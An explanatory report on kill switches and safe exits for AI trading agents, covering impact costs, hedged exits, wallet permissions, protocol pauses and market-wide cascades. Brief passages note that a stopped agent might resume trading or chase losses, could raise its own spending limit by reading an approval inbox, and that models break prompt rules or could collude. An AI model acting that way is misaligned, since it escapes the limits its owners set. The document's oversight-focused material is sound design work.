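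| Time taken | Expected cost | Standard deviation | Cost in a bad case (1 in 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $25,000 | $577,000 | $975,000 |
| 1/4 day | $100,000 | $289,000 | $575,000 |
| 1/8 day | $200,000 | $204,000 | $536,000 |
| 1/16 day | $400,000 | $144,000 | $637,000 |

The last column shows the cost that the firm would exceed one time in 20 if results followed a normal distribution. Selling over an eighth of a day instead of a whole day adds $175,000 to the expected cost but lowers this bad-case cost by about $439,000. Selling twice as fast as that raises both costs. A firm that wants to limit its worst losses would therefore take most of an hour to complete this sale.

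For a small position, the trade-off almost disappears. In the same model, selling $30,000 of this share within a minute has an expected impact cost of less than $4, which is probably less than the cost of the gap between buying and selling prices.

Selling at an even pace costs the least on average, but Almgren and Chriss show that a firm that wants less risk should sell faster at first and then slow down. Under their assumptions, the firm can work out the whole schedule before it starts, so a simple program can carry it out. They also warn that an unexpected event during the sale may call for a new schedule, so someone should watch the market and be able to pause the program.

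### What linear impact leaves out

The example assumes that doubling the selling speed doubles the impact on the price. In measurements of real markets, however, the price usually moves roughly in proportion to the square root of the order's size. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) lists earlier studies of US, Spanish and London shares that estimated the exponent at 0.5 to 0.7, where 0.5 is a square root and 1 is a straight line.

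Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested this on Apple shares. The public data do not identify traders, so the study grouped trades into 1,012 probable large orders. A square-root curve explained 95 per cent of the variation in average impact across groups of different sizes, compared with 20 per cent for a straight line. Its formula is:

price change ÷ daily volatility = 0.69 × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

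Grouping anonymous trades tends to exaggerate the impact of a single trader, so the study also gives a corrected figure of 0.34. For the $50 million sale, the two figures imply that the price ends 0.15 to 0.31 per cent lower. If the price follows the curve throughout the sale, the average loss is two-thirds of that, or about $51,000 to $103,000 in total. This is two to four times the linear estimate for a one-day sale.

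The square-root formula does not include how long a sale takes, so it cannot show how much more a 24-minute sale costs. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the formula holds for sales that are neither very fast nor very slow and that make up a small enough share of the volume. A sale at 80 per cent of normal volume is outside that range, so the $400,000 estimate in the table is much less certain than the $25,000 one.

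Both formulas also assume normal trading. After a serious fault, buyers may withdraw, the exchange may halt the share, or other firms may be selling too. If the agent's own orders have pushed the price away from its usual level, some of that movement may reverse after they stop, so waiting could help or hurt the firm, depending on the direction of the reversal.

### Closing both halves of a hedge

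Operators can usually leave a hedged position open longer than an unhedged one. Suppose a firm owns $50 million of one stock and is short $50 million of a similar one. Each stock has a daily volatility of 2 per cent, but because they tend to move together, the difference between their returns has a daily volatility of 0.4 per cent.

| What the firm holds | Daily risk (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
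| Both legs | $200,000 |
| Only one leg | $1 million |

Closing either leg alone halves the amount the firm has in the market but makes its daily risk five times as large. If the firm closes both legs at an even pace over one day, the linear model gives an expected cost of $50,000, because the firm pays for two trades, and a standard deviation of about $115,000. Selling a single unhedged leg in 24 minutes has eight times the expected cost and a larger standard deviation.

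The exit program should therefore close the two legs at the same pace. A firm might allow a gap of up to $1 million between them, and pause one leg if trading in the other stops. This assumes the two share prices continue to move together, which is less certain if the faulty agent has distorted one of them.

When a position combines several options, closing the wrong one can greatly increase the possible loss. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives the example of a trader who sells one put option and buys another as protection. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. The trader receives $100 for a contract covering 100 shares and can lose at most $400 while holding both options. Without the protective option, the possible loss rises to $9,900.

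A reduce-only order would not prevent this mistake, because selling the protective option reduces a position. The program has to close both options in a single order or first buy back the one that creates the obligation. It also needs to calculate the largest possible loss after each step. Wang and Saxena reviewed 22 systems that could place orders, and only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss before opening a position.

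### Why the agent should not manage its own exit

The agent should not carry out the exit, even though it has the most information about the strategy. A stop usually means that someone has found a reason to doubt the agent's decisions, and letting it close its positions would let it trade again. It might also try to recover the loss during the exit.

A person can close a few positions by hand. For a larger exit, the firm needs a simple program that follows fixed instructions on which positions to close, how much of each to close, the deadline, the worst acceptable price and the share of market volume to trade. The program should have its own login and kill switch.

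Where possible, the program should send reduce-only orders. If it tries to sell 600 shares just after a stop-loss has sold 200 of them, an ordinary order would leave the firm short 200 shares, while a reduce-only order would sell only the remaining 400. If a broker or venue does not support these orders, the gateway must do the same check, counting exit orders that are still working. A hedge that adds a new position cannot be reduce-only, so it needs the risk officer's separate approval.

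### Everbright Securities, 16 August 2013

A sensible hedge can still be illegal. Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, ran an automated strategy that traded baskets of shares against exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose units trade like shares. Shortly after 11:05 on 16 August 2013, a fault in its system sent 26,082 unintended orders, worth 23.4 billion yuan, in about two seconds. Orders worth 7.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion at the time) were executed. The main Shanghai share index rose by more than 5 per cent within minutes.

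Everbright now held a huge position it had not meant to buy. Chinese rules prevented it from selling the shares on the day it bought them, so it reduced its risk in other ways. It shorted stock-index futures to offset losses if the market fell, and converted some of the shares into ETF units that it could sell that day. During the lunch break, a company official denied press reports of a mistake. Everbright kept reducing its risk this way after the market reopened at 13:00, but did not announce the error until 14:22.

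The China Securities Regulatory Commission ruled that the error was inside information, because disclosing it would have affected the prices of the futures and ETFs. The people who bought from Everbright did not know that a mistake had caused the morning's rise. The regulator calculated that Everbright had gained or avoided losing about 87 million yuan. It confiscated that sum and fined the firm five times as much, for a total of about 523 million yuan. It also banned four managers from the securities and futures industries for life.

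One of them, Yang Jianbo, who ran the trading unit, sued the regulator, arguing that the sales were ordinary hedging under the firm's existing trading policy. He lost in 2014 and again on appeal in 2015.

This case complicates the usual advice not to publicise a large open position before closing it. If the error is big enough to move the market, the firm may have to disclose it before trading, even though other traders can then use the information against it. Holding the position for an hour may be the only lawful choice. Yang's defence failed, so a firm can't assume that a hedging plan written in advance will protect it legally. Countries define inside information differently, so the firm should get legal advice for each market in advance and name a lawyer or compliance officer the operator can reach at once.

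### Forced sales and exits agreed in advance

A firm that trades with borrowed money may not get to choose when it sells. Its lender, often a bank or broker, requires it to keep a minimum amount of its own money in the account. If losses take the account below that minimum, the lender makes a margin call, which is a demand that the firm add money or reduce its positions.

Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and holds $400 million of shares. A 10 per cent fall leaves it with $360 million of shares and $60 million of its own money, so the ratio between them rises from four to six. To return to four, it has to sell $120 million of shares, a third of its remaining holding. If it had started with $200 million of shares, it would need to sell only $20 million after the same fall to return to its original ratio.

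Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet heavily on AI companies, had to make such a sale in July 2026. People chose its positions, so this was not a failure of an AI agent. According to press reports collected in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026), the fund managed about $45 billion at its peak and held listed shares worth up to four times its own money. When many AI-related shares fell 30 per cent or more in two weeks, it faced margin calls on its long and short positions.

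The banks that had lent to the fund pressured it, according to Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026). The fund then sold most or all of its listed shares to Citadel, another hedge fund. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) describes the amount sold as "the bulk", while Aldridge and Krawciw report that it was the whole listed portfolio. They add that Citadel bought the shares at a discount and that the fund shrank to about $10 billion within weeks.

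Citadel had more time and money. By August it had sold more than 80 per cent of the positions and carried out almost 100 block trades worth more than $4 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel offloads 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio*. *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) reports that Citadel made a profit on the positions. Some of that profit may have come from later market movements, but the episode shows why a seller with a deadline is at a disadvantage.

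Aldridge and Krawciw argue for reducing risk in steps agreed before a crisis, with someone other than the portfolio manager setting and reviewing the steps. For an agent's account, a firm might use these, measured by how much of the lender's limit the account has used:

| Share of the limit used | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| 50% | Block new positions |
| 70% | Close half of each strategy, keeping its hedges in step |
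| 85% | Begin the default exit for everything |

The firm then starts selling before the lender can demand it, while it can still choose the order and speed of the sales. These thresholds are illustrations. A position that takes a day to sell needs lower thresholds than one that takes a minute.

The main objection to automatic exits is that they can sell at the bottom of a brief fall. Aldridge and Krawciw acknowledge that software enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. If other traders learn the thresholds, they may sell first and buy back from the firm at a lower price. Many agents with similar thresholds may also sell at the same time.

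Testing can weed out some bad exit rules. *Optimal Stop-Loss and Take-Profit Parameterization for Autonomous Trading Agent Swarm* (Li, Laryea and Ihlamur, 2026) reports that builders of automated crypto traders focus on when to buy and rarely test their exit rules systematically. The researchers replayed more than 900 past trades with different exits and found that tighter loss limits and earlier profit-taking generally worked better. Because the newest trades came from an unusual period of war-driven prices, they mixed old and new trades at random for the main comparison. An exit rule that performs well on mixed data may still fail in the next unusual period, and a replay cannot show how a large emergency sale would have moved the price.

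Even so, a tested plan is better than one improvised during a crisis. The firm can let the risk officer delay an automatic exit once, for a fixed time and with a written reason. The trader and the agent should not have that power.

### When there is no safe state to return to

A kill switch cannot always return everything to a safe state, because some actions cannot be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives the example of a sent email. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that trades are easier to reverse than some other automated decisions. A firm can usually close a bad position at a cost, but it cannot undo the harm to a customer whose legitimate payment it declined.

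A trade can't always be undone. The market may be closed, or a share may have no buyers. The seller of an option may already have had to buy the underlying shares. An agent may also have told a client that a trade is complete, and the client may have acted on that message.

Closing every position can also increase risk. Suppose a European manufacturer expects to receive $50 million from American customers and uses an agent to sell dollars for future delivery, which protects it against a fall in the dollar. If someone closes all the agent's positions, the screen shows no positions, but the manufacturer is again exposed to a fall in the dollar on the full $50 million. When this agent is stopped, the right default is to keep the hedge and have a person maintain it.

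The objection is a good reason to define the least harmful state separately for each strategy. That state may be a balanced pair, a hedge under human control or no position. The agent should not be allowed to begin a strategy unless someone can describe an acceptable state to stop in and a way to reach it without the agent.

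## Agents that trade from a blockchain wallet

An agent that trades from a blockchain wallet often has no broker or venue that could block its account. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a wallet is an account on that ledger, controlled by a secret key. On Ethereum and similar networks, most trades are calls to smart contracts, which are public programs that hold and move tokens by fixed rules. A protocol is a group of these contracts that provides a service such as lending or exchange.

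The network executes any validly signed transaction that pays its fee. As Algithami explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), anyone who holds the key can control the assets, and nobody can roll back a transaction once it is final. The owner therefore has to build the kill switch into the wallet and its permissions before the agent starts.

### Five ways to stop the agent

Two kinds of permission matter here. A session key lets an agent perform only certain actions for a set time. A token approval lets a contract or another account take up to a set amount of one token from the wallet.

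| Stop | Who can trigger it | How long it takes | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sign | Owner or wallet provider | Takes effect at once | Transactions already signed, other copies of the key |
| Revoke a session key | Owner, and in some designs the key's holder | At once if a server checks the key, otherwise the next block or later | Trades already made, the agent's other keys |
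| Remove token approvals | Owner, or someone the owner has authorised | Next block or later | Tokens the agent can send directly |
| Spending limit in the wallet's contract | Nobody; it applies automatically | No delay | Losses within the limit |
| Pause the protocol | The protocol's key holders, council or voters | Minutes to weeks | The agent's trading in other protocols |

Refusing to sign the agent's requests is usually the best main kill switch, but it works only if the agent never holds the wallet's key. In most agent wallets, the provider keeps the key in secure hardware and checks each request before signing it. Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026) compares several of these products. Alchemy's own command-line sessions, Turnkey and Cobo check permissions on a server, so a revoked agent's next request fails immediately. Crossmint stores permissions in the wallet's contract, so removing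 an agent takes effect only after the network processes a transaction.

Alchemy, which sells a server-based product, recommends a server-based kill switch. Its point about speed is sound, but a limit in the contract still applies if the provider's server fails or an attacker takes it over. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) favours a hybrid, with hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, but notes that controls on the blockchain can be rigid, expensive and too public for institutions. An owner can use the server to stop the agent and the contract to limit the damage if the server fails to stop it.

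Coinbase's Spend Permissions are one such cap. The owner sets the token, the amount and the period, and a contract enforces them. According to Base's *Spend Permissions*, either the owner's account or the spender can revoke the permission, and revocation is permanent, so the agent stays stopped until the owner grants a new one. The allowance resets at the start of each period. With a limit of $1,000 a day, a faulty agent could spend $1,000 just before the reset and another $1,000 just after.

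### What current agent wallets let the owner control

MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes two settings for its agent wallet. Guard Mode limits the agent to approved networks, addresses and token recipients, caps how much can leave the wallet in any 24 hours, and requires the owner's approval for anything else. Beast Mode drops those limits and requires approval only for transactions that look malicious or risky. Switching to Guard Mode takes effect immediately, while switching to Beast Mode needs the owner's approval through a phone or email. Only the riskier change should need extra approval, as with restarting an agent after it has been stopped.

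The 24-hour cap measures turnover, so if the agent swaps $10 of one token for ether and then swaps the ether for another token, MetaMask counts $20. That helps against an agent that trades back and forth, but MetaMask's *Outflow policy* lists some gaps. The cap does not count signed permissions such as Permit2, which let someone else move tokens later, and it can be imprecise for transactions sent outside MetaMask's system. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, neither mode applies if the user supplies the wallet's secret phrase and keeps the key locally.

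A request that needs approval stays in a queue until the owner responds. After a stop, the owner should reject everything in that queue, because approving an old request out of habit would let the trade go ahead.

Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* lets the owner set caps per session and per transaction in the wallet's interface. Coinbase says the agent cannot change them. According to AWS, when a Coinbase wallet is used through Amazon's cloud service, the owner's permission for an agent to sign lasts 7 to 90 days, with a default of 30. The owner can revoke it at any time, but an agent the owner has forgotten may be able to sign for another month.

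Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, lets owners set transfer limits and lists of permitted addresses. Every change requires a code that Circle emails to the address used for the agent's session. An owner who urgently needs to lower a limit still has to wait for that email. If the agent can read the same inbox, it may be able to raise its own limit, so the codes should go to an inbox it cannot open.

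### Withdrawing a transaction already sent

No command can recall a transaction once the wallet has signed and sent it. It waits in a public pool until a validator, one of the computers that extend the ledger, includes it in a block. Ethereum selects a validator to produce a block every 12 seconds, according to Cyfrin Updraft's *The lifecycle of a transaction*.

The owner can try to cancel a pending trade by replacing it. Each transaction from an account carries a number, called a nonce, and the network executes only one transaction for each nonce. The owner signs a new transaction that has the same nonce but transfers nothing, and offers a higher fee so that validators prefer it. Blocknative's *Ethereum Speed Up Transactions* puts the necessary increase at 10 per cent or more. It also calls these replacements a convention, not a standard, so a validator may still include the original trade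 first, in which case the cancellation fails.

Nonces also affect how quickly the owner can remove an approval. An ordinary Ethereum account's transactions execute in nonce order. Suppose the agent has five trades pending, numbered 41 to 45. A transaction numbered 46 that removes an approval has to wait for all five. If the owner numbers it 41 and pays a higher fee, it replaces the oldest trade and executes before the rest. Trades 42 to 45 then fail if they need that approval, but the owner has to replace any that don't need it to stop them.

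A stop that needs a transaction can take effect no sooner than the next block. On Ethereum, someone who sends it at a random moment waits 6 seconds on average and up to 12. If the fee is too low for the next ten blocks, the wait grows by two minutes. Fees tend to rise when prices fall sharply and many people are trying to trade, which is also when an owner is most likely to need the stop. The wallet should therefore hold enough ether for several expensive transactions at all times. The owner can also set a high maximum fee in advance, because Ethereum charges the going rate rather than the maximum.

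Pending transactions are public, so an attacker who controls the agent may see the owner's revocation before it takes effect and pay a higher fee to have their own transaction processed first. Revoking on a server avoids this because the revocation never appears among the pending transactions.

Some networks discard delayed transactions. Arbitrum, which processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and later records them there, by default rejects any transaction it has not put in order within 12 seconds, according to its *Sequencer architecture and transaction flow*. The signature may still be valid, so the agent's software could submit the transaction again. A deadline inside the trade itself, which many exchange contracts support, is more reliable. If the wallet refuses to sign any swap without a 30-second deadline, a forgotten trade cannot execute an hour later at a bad price.

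### How quickly protocols have paused

Many protocols can pause some or all of their contracts, mainly to defend against attacks on the protocol, which can also threaten an agent's deposits. The owner of a faulty agent can ask for a pause but usually cannot trigger one, and a protocol is unlikely to suspend service for all its users because of one customer's agent.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collects 705 incidents and examines 52 emergency interventions with verifiable timing. It measures the time from detection to the pause or freeze, and scores how much of the loss each intervention contained.

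| Who acted | Interventions | Typical time after detection | Average containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A delegated council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| A community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

Votes were mostly used to recover money that someone had already frozen, so the last column does not show that slower decisions work better. Nine council cases are also too few to establish that councils outperform key holders. The times leave out any period before anyone noticed the attack, and in the 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge that period lasted six days.

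A pause that takes half an hour is too slow to stop an attack that finishes in one transaction, but it can prevent the next attempt. On 18 April 2026, an attacker took tokens worth about $292 million from Kelp DAO's bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Kelp's key holders paused its contracts about 46 minutes later and blocked two further attempts, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). The security company BlockSec reports that the pause stopped an attempt to take another $95 million.

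A pause can also be unavailable or incomplete. When attackers exploited the exchange protocol Balancer in November 2025, its team could pause the newer pools, but its power to pause some older ones had expired. During the same attack, the Sonic network froze suspected attacker accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers but not signed permissions, which an attacker used to move tokens through another account. As a result, 78.5 per cent of the funds were lost.

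### The pause key as a point of failure

The main objection to pause functions is that they give a few people power over a system designed to run without them. A thief or a government that obtains the keys can freeze everyone's money, and an attacker could profit by betting on a price fall and then triggering a pause. Elem and Talmon treat this concentration of power as a constant drawback for a protocol, even if nobody ever uses it. The lending protocol MakerDAO, now called Sky, eventually retired its emergency shutdown, which someone could have triggered maliciously.

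The seriousness of this objection depends on what the key can do. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), which covers protocols whose token holders vote on the rules, accepts that a faster response generally moves authority to fewer hands. But it distinguishes a narrow power to pause from an unrestricted power to upgrade, which could let someone rewrite the contracts and take the money. A thief with a pause-only key can cause delay and losses but cannot withdraw the deposits.

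A pause can be narrow. A lending protocol, for example, can pause liquidations while still letting borrowers repay. Narrow pauses do not seem less effective than broad ones. In Elem and Talmon's sample, actions against one account or function took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 minutes for actions against a whole protocol or network, and contained at least as much of the loss.

Time limits are harder to get right, as Balancer's older pools show. Elem and Talmon recommend renewing emergency councils' mandates periodically and ending a pause power only after the code has met security milestones, not on a fixed date.

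The objection is much weaker for an agent's own wallet, because a misused stop affects only the owner. The owner can also give someone a key that can revoke but not spend. MetaMask's *Use approval revocation permission* describes one such permission, which lets another party remove the wallet's token approvals during an attack.

### A borrower stopped while collateral falls

Stopping an agent that has borrowed money can be dangerous, because the loan stays open. Lending protocols require collateral worth more than the loan. If the loan exceeds a set share of the collateral's value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation, and it needs no action from the borrower.

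Suppose an agent deposits 10 ether when the price is $3,000 and borrows $18,000 of USDC. The protocol allows liquidation once the loan reaches 80 per cent of the collateral's value. The price at which this happens is:

liquidation price = loan ÷ (units of collateral × liquidation threshold)

The liquidation price is $18,000 ÷ (10 × 0.8), or $2,250. The agent plans to repay $4,000 if ether falls to $2,500, which would lower the liquidation price to $1,750.

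| Ether price | Collateral | Loan as a share of collateral, no repayment | Same share after repaying $4,000 at $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $30,000 | 60% | – |
| $2,500 | $25,000 | 72% | 56% |
| $2,250 | $22,500 | 80%, liquidation begins | 62% |

If someone stops the agent at $2,600 by making the wallet refuse every signature, the agent cannot make the repayment at $2,500. Ether can fall 13 per cent in a day, which would take the price from $2,600 to about $2,250. If a liquidator then repays half the loan and receives a 5 per cent bonus, it pays $9,000 and takes ether worth $9,450. The owner loses $450 and has sold 4.2 ether at a low price. The remaining loan can be liquidated again at about $1,940.

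The stop should therefore block new borrowing and collateral withdrawals but still allow repayments and extra collateral. The owner can keep a second key, out of the agent's reach, that can only repay this loan or add to its collateral. Some lending protocols also accept repayment from any account, so the owner can use a different wallet. Either way, the owner needs USDC or ether available. Adding 2 ether, for example, would lower the liquidation price to $1,875.

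The owner should not remove every approval first, because the lending contract may need one to collect the repayment. Leaving the loan open is also unsafe, even if the price recovers, because interest at 6 per cent a year adds about $90 a month to the loan and raises the liquidation price by about $11 a month.

### Pools, half-finished transfers and old approvals

A liquidity pool is a contract that holds two or more tokens and trades them with anyone at a price set by a formula. People who deposit tokens share the trading fees. If an agent has deposited tokens, the pool keeps trading them after the agent has stopped, and the mix of tokens changes as prices move.

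Suppose the agent has put 5 ether and $15,000 of USDC into a pool that keeps the two halves equal in value. If ether falls from $3,000 to $2,250, other traders sell ether to the pool until the deposit consists of about 5.77 ether and $12,990. The owner now holds more of the falling token, and before fees the deposit is worth about $270 less than if the tokens had stayed in the wallet. That may be tolerable for a few days, giving the owner time to compare the costs of waiting and withdrawing. Some pools let depositors choose a price range within which their tokens are traded. A deposit there can turn entirely into the falling token and stop earning fees, so it needs attention sooner.

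Transfers between blockchains can stop halfway. USDC, for instance, can move by "burn and mint", in which a contract destroys the tokens on one chain and another contract creates them on the other. If the agent stops in between, the tokens are on neither chain, and a display that adds up wallet balances will show them as missing. The owner should find the burn transaction and check whether the mint has happened. If the bridge needs another transaction to finish, someone has to send it and pay the fee on the destination chain. Finishing the transfer is usually safer than reversing it, and sending the amount again could move twice as much as intended.

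The strategy record for a transfer between chains should list both chains, the amount, the destination address and the identifier of each transaction. The arrival of tokens on the destination chain does not prove that the transfer is valid. In the Kelp attack, the bridge released tokens on Ethereum for message number 308, although the supposed source chain had sent only 307 messages.

Old approvals are easy to forget because they do not appear in the wallet's balance. An agent may have approved a dozen contracts, some for unlimited amounts, and those approvals remain in force after the agent is shut down. If an attacker later finds a flaw in one of the contracts, the attacker may be able to take tokens that the owner deposits months afterwards. The owner should remove each approval individually once the loans and pools no longer need it.

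Signed permissions are harder to find because they may leave no trace on the blockchain until someone uses them. The signing service should log every signature, including those that are not transactions, and refuse to sign any permission without a short expiry. If the log is incomplete or the agent may have copied the wallet's key, the owner should move the remaining tokens to a new wallet with a new key. Loans and some deposits cannot be moved as easily, so the owner has to repay or withdraw them first, and anyone else with the old key may be trying to do the same.

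## What happens when many agents stop at once

When one agent stops, other traders usually take its place, with little effect on the market. When many stop at once, each firm may be protecting itself sensibly and still make the market worse for everyone. With fewer agents offering to buy, each new sale pushes the price down further, and firms that sell their stopped agents' positions add to the selling.

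Firms are usually advised to give every trading algorithm its own stop, but they can cause volatility if they set the limits at similar levels. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* quotes Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, as wanting internal stop limits on every trading algorithm and human oversight that includes a kill switch. Hall was giving a personal view in a May 2024 speech on how firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much).

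### From a falling price to more selling

Suppose ten firms each run an agent that holds shares in the same company, priced at $100. Each firm has chosen a price at which it will stop its agent and sell all its shares, and each of these sales lowers the price by $1. Three firms have set their trigger at $97, three at $95 and four at $92. Bad news then lowers the price to $97.

| Round | Price at the start | Firms that sell | Price afterwards |
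|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $97 | 3, with triggers at $97 | $94 |
| 2 | $94 | 3, with triggers at $95 | $91 |
| 3 | $91 | 4, with triggers at $92 | $87 |

The news caused $3 of the fall and the stops caused $10. Each round of selling pushed the price past the next trigger, so it ended where it would have if all ten firms had chosen $97. If the triggers had been $2 apart, at $97, $95, $93 and so on, the first sale would have taken the price to $96 and no other firm would have sold.

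When triggers are spread evenly below the starting price, the result is roughly:

total fall = fall caused by the news ÷ (1 − fall per sale × triggers per dollar)

If each sale lowers the price by $1 and there is one trigger every $2, the stops double the original fall. If each $1 fall triggers enough sales to lower the price by at least another $1, the selling continues until every trigger has fired or new buyers arrive.

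Each sale also lowers the price more when buyers withdraw. Suppose ten market-making agents, which post prices to buy and sell all day, each offer to buy 1,000 shares at every cent below the current price. A sale of 10,000 shares uses up the offers one cent below that price. If nine of the agents stop, the same sale uses up all the offers down to ten cents below it. A switch that only blocks and cancels orders can therefore deepen a fall without selling anything.

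Halts prevented the crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation because they stopped agents that were selling. A halt can worsen a fall in prices if it stops agents that were buying, or if it automatically sells the agents' holdings.

### Why AI agents may stop together

Agents built on the same model may interpret a news item the same way and sell together, causing them all to hit their loss limits. A broker that offers ready-made agents to millions of customers probably also gives most of those agents the same default limits. An outage at a model provider could stop thousands of agents at once, regardless of price movements.

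In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee found that agents at different institutions could amplify volatility by reacting to similar information, even if each worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46 per cent of respondents had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial businesses' use of agents in general, so the share with trading agents is probably smaller.

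Investors also crowd into the same trades without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market contacts told the Bank that these funds had helped push up French bond yields by cutting their positions. The effect on other markets, including British government bonds, was limited. It is unclear whether AI agents would crowd into the same trades more than these funds already do.

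### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The clearest evidence of what happens when trading systems withdraw together comes from the US flash crash, which involved conventional algorithms. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by CFTC and SEC staff. US shares had already fallen that day when a mutual fund group began selling futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to hedge shares it owned.

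| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund group's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders exchange more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their combined holding |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic control at CME pauses the futures for five seconds |
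| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon starts to recover |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers vanish in many individual shares, and some trades take place at a cent |

The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. As high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. But buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. A program that closes a stopped agent's positions can fail in the same way if it ties its trading to volume and has no price limit.

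CME disputed how much the sale was to blame, since it was a small part of the day's volume and more than half of it came after the low. That dispute matters less for what happened next in individual shares, where many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices had moved past preset thresholds. Before restarting, staff had to check whether the prices were real, whether their positions were within limits, and whether exchanges might cancel some trades and leave the firm with only one side of a hedge. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely.

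So few real offers remained that some orders matched "stub quotes", prices such as one cent that market makers posted only to meet a duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The report concluded that a liquidity crisis can develop when many firms withdraw at once, even though one firm's pause may do little harm.

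The official account contains evidence for and against stops. Hundreds of private pauses, each sensible for the firm that made it, helped empty the market in individual shares, but a single pause for everyone in the futures market gave buyers time to return.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges forcibly closed a large number of positions in October 2025, after President Trump announced a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded above $120,000 that day, fell to about $105,000, and some smaller coins briefly lost more than half their value. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders.

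Much of the trading was in perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and have no expiry date. Traders put up a small amount of their own money as collateral, and the exchange closes their positions when losses have used up most of it. To close out a trader who bet on a rise, the exchange sells, which lowers the price and brings the next trader closer to being closed out. This is the same loop as in the first example, except that here the exchange sets and activates most of the triggers.

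Exchanges have another automatic step for losses that the collateral cannot cover. In a futures contract, one trader's gain is another's loss, so the exchange cannot pay the winner in full if the loser runs out of money. It first uses an insurance fund. If that isn't enough, it forcibly closes winning positions on the other side, which is called automatic deleveraging. Exchanges commonly start with the positions that combine high profit with high borrowing. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that the exchange Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes.

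A winning position may be one half of a hedge. Suppose an agent owns 1,000 coins bought at $100 and has sold futures on 1,000 coins as protection. At $70, it has lost $30,000 on the coins and gained $30,000 on the futures. If the exchange then closes the futures and the price falls to $55, the agent loses another $15,000 on the coins with nothing to offset it.

The exchange may not know about the coins, especially if the agent holds them elsewhere, so it treats the futures as a profitable bet. Defenders of deleveraging usually say that it keeps the exchange solvent and lets the winners keep the profit they have made so far. That is a reasonable answer for someone who was simply betting on a fall, but a poor one for a hedger, who needed the protection for as long as it held the coins.

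A firm's kill switch cannot prevent the loss of a hedge, and may make it harder to repair. A stopped agent cannot replace the hedge, and the firm may not notice the loss if its screen shows only the agent's own orders. The firm needs an alert for any position that changes without an order from the firm. It also needs an exit that still works when one half of a hedged position is missing, such as selling as many coins as the lost hedge covered or hedging them at another exchange.

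### What the Bank of England is studying

The proposal that most resembles a kill switch for a whole market comes from Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June (Breeden, 2026), she asked whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown". She raised this as one of several questions for research and did not specify who would operate such a switch or what would trigger it.

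The other questions were whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, and whether the agents' objectives could include public policy goals. An agent might, for example, be told to avoid selling quickly into a falling market. Such an instruction would be hard to rely on, because Luo and colleagues found that models break rules in their prompts, and because the agent's owner may want it to sell. Breeden also noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly.

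Breeden told Parliament in April that the Bank of England would test for "herding" that could amplify sales in a crisis, according to *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026). The Bank is doing this through Project Logos, with Germany's central bank (the Bundesbank) and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks.

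BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some fund managers follow fixed rules and others are agents based on large language models. Researchers will test both kinds under controlled conditions and compare how they interpret information, divide their money between investments and respond to constraints over time. The comparison matters because the fixed-rule managers may herd too, and if both groups sell together to the same extent, the language model is not the cause.

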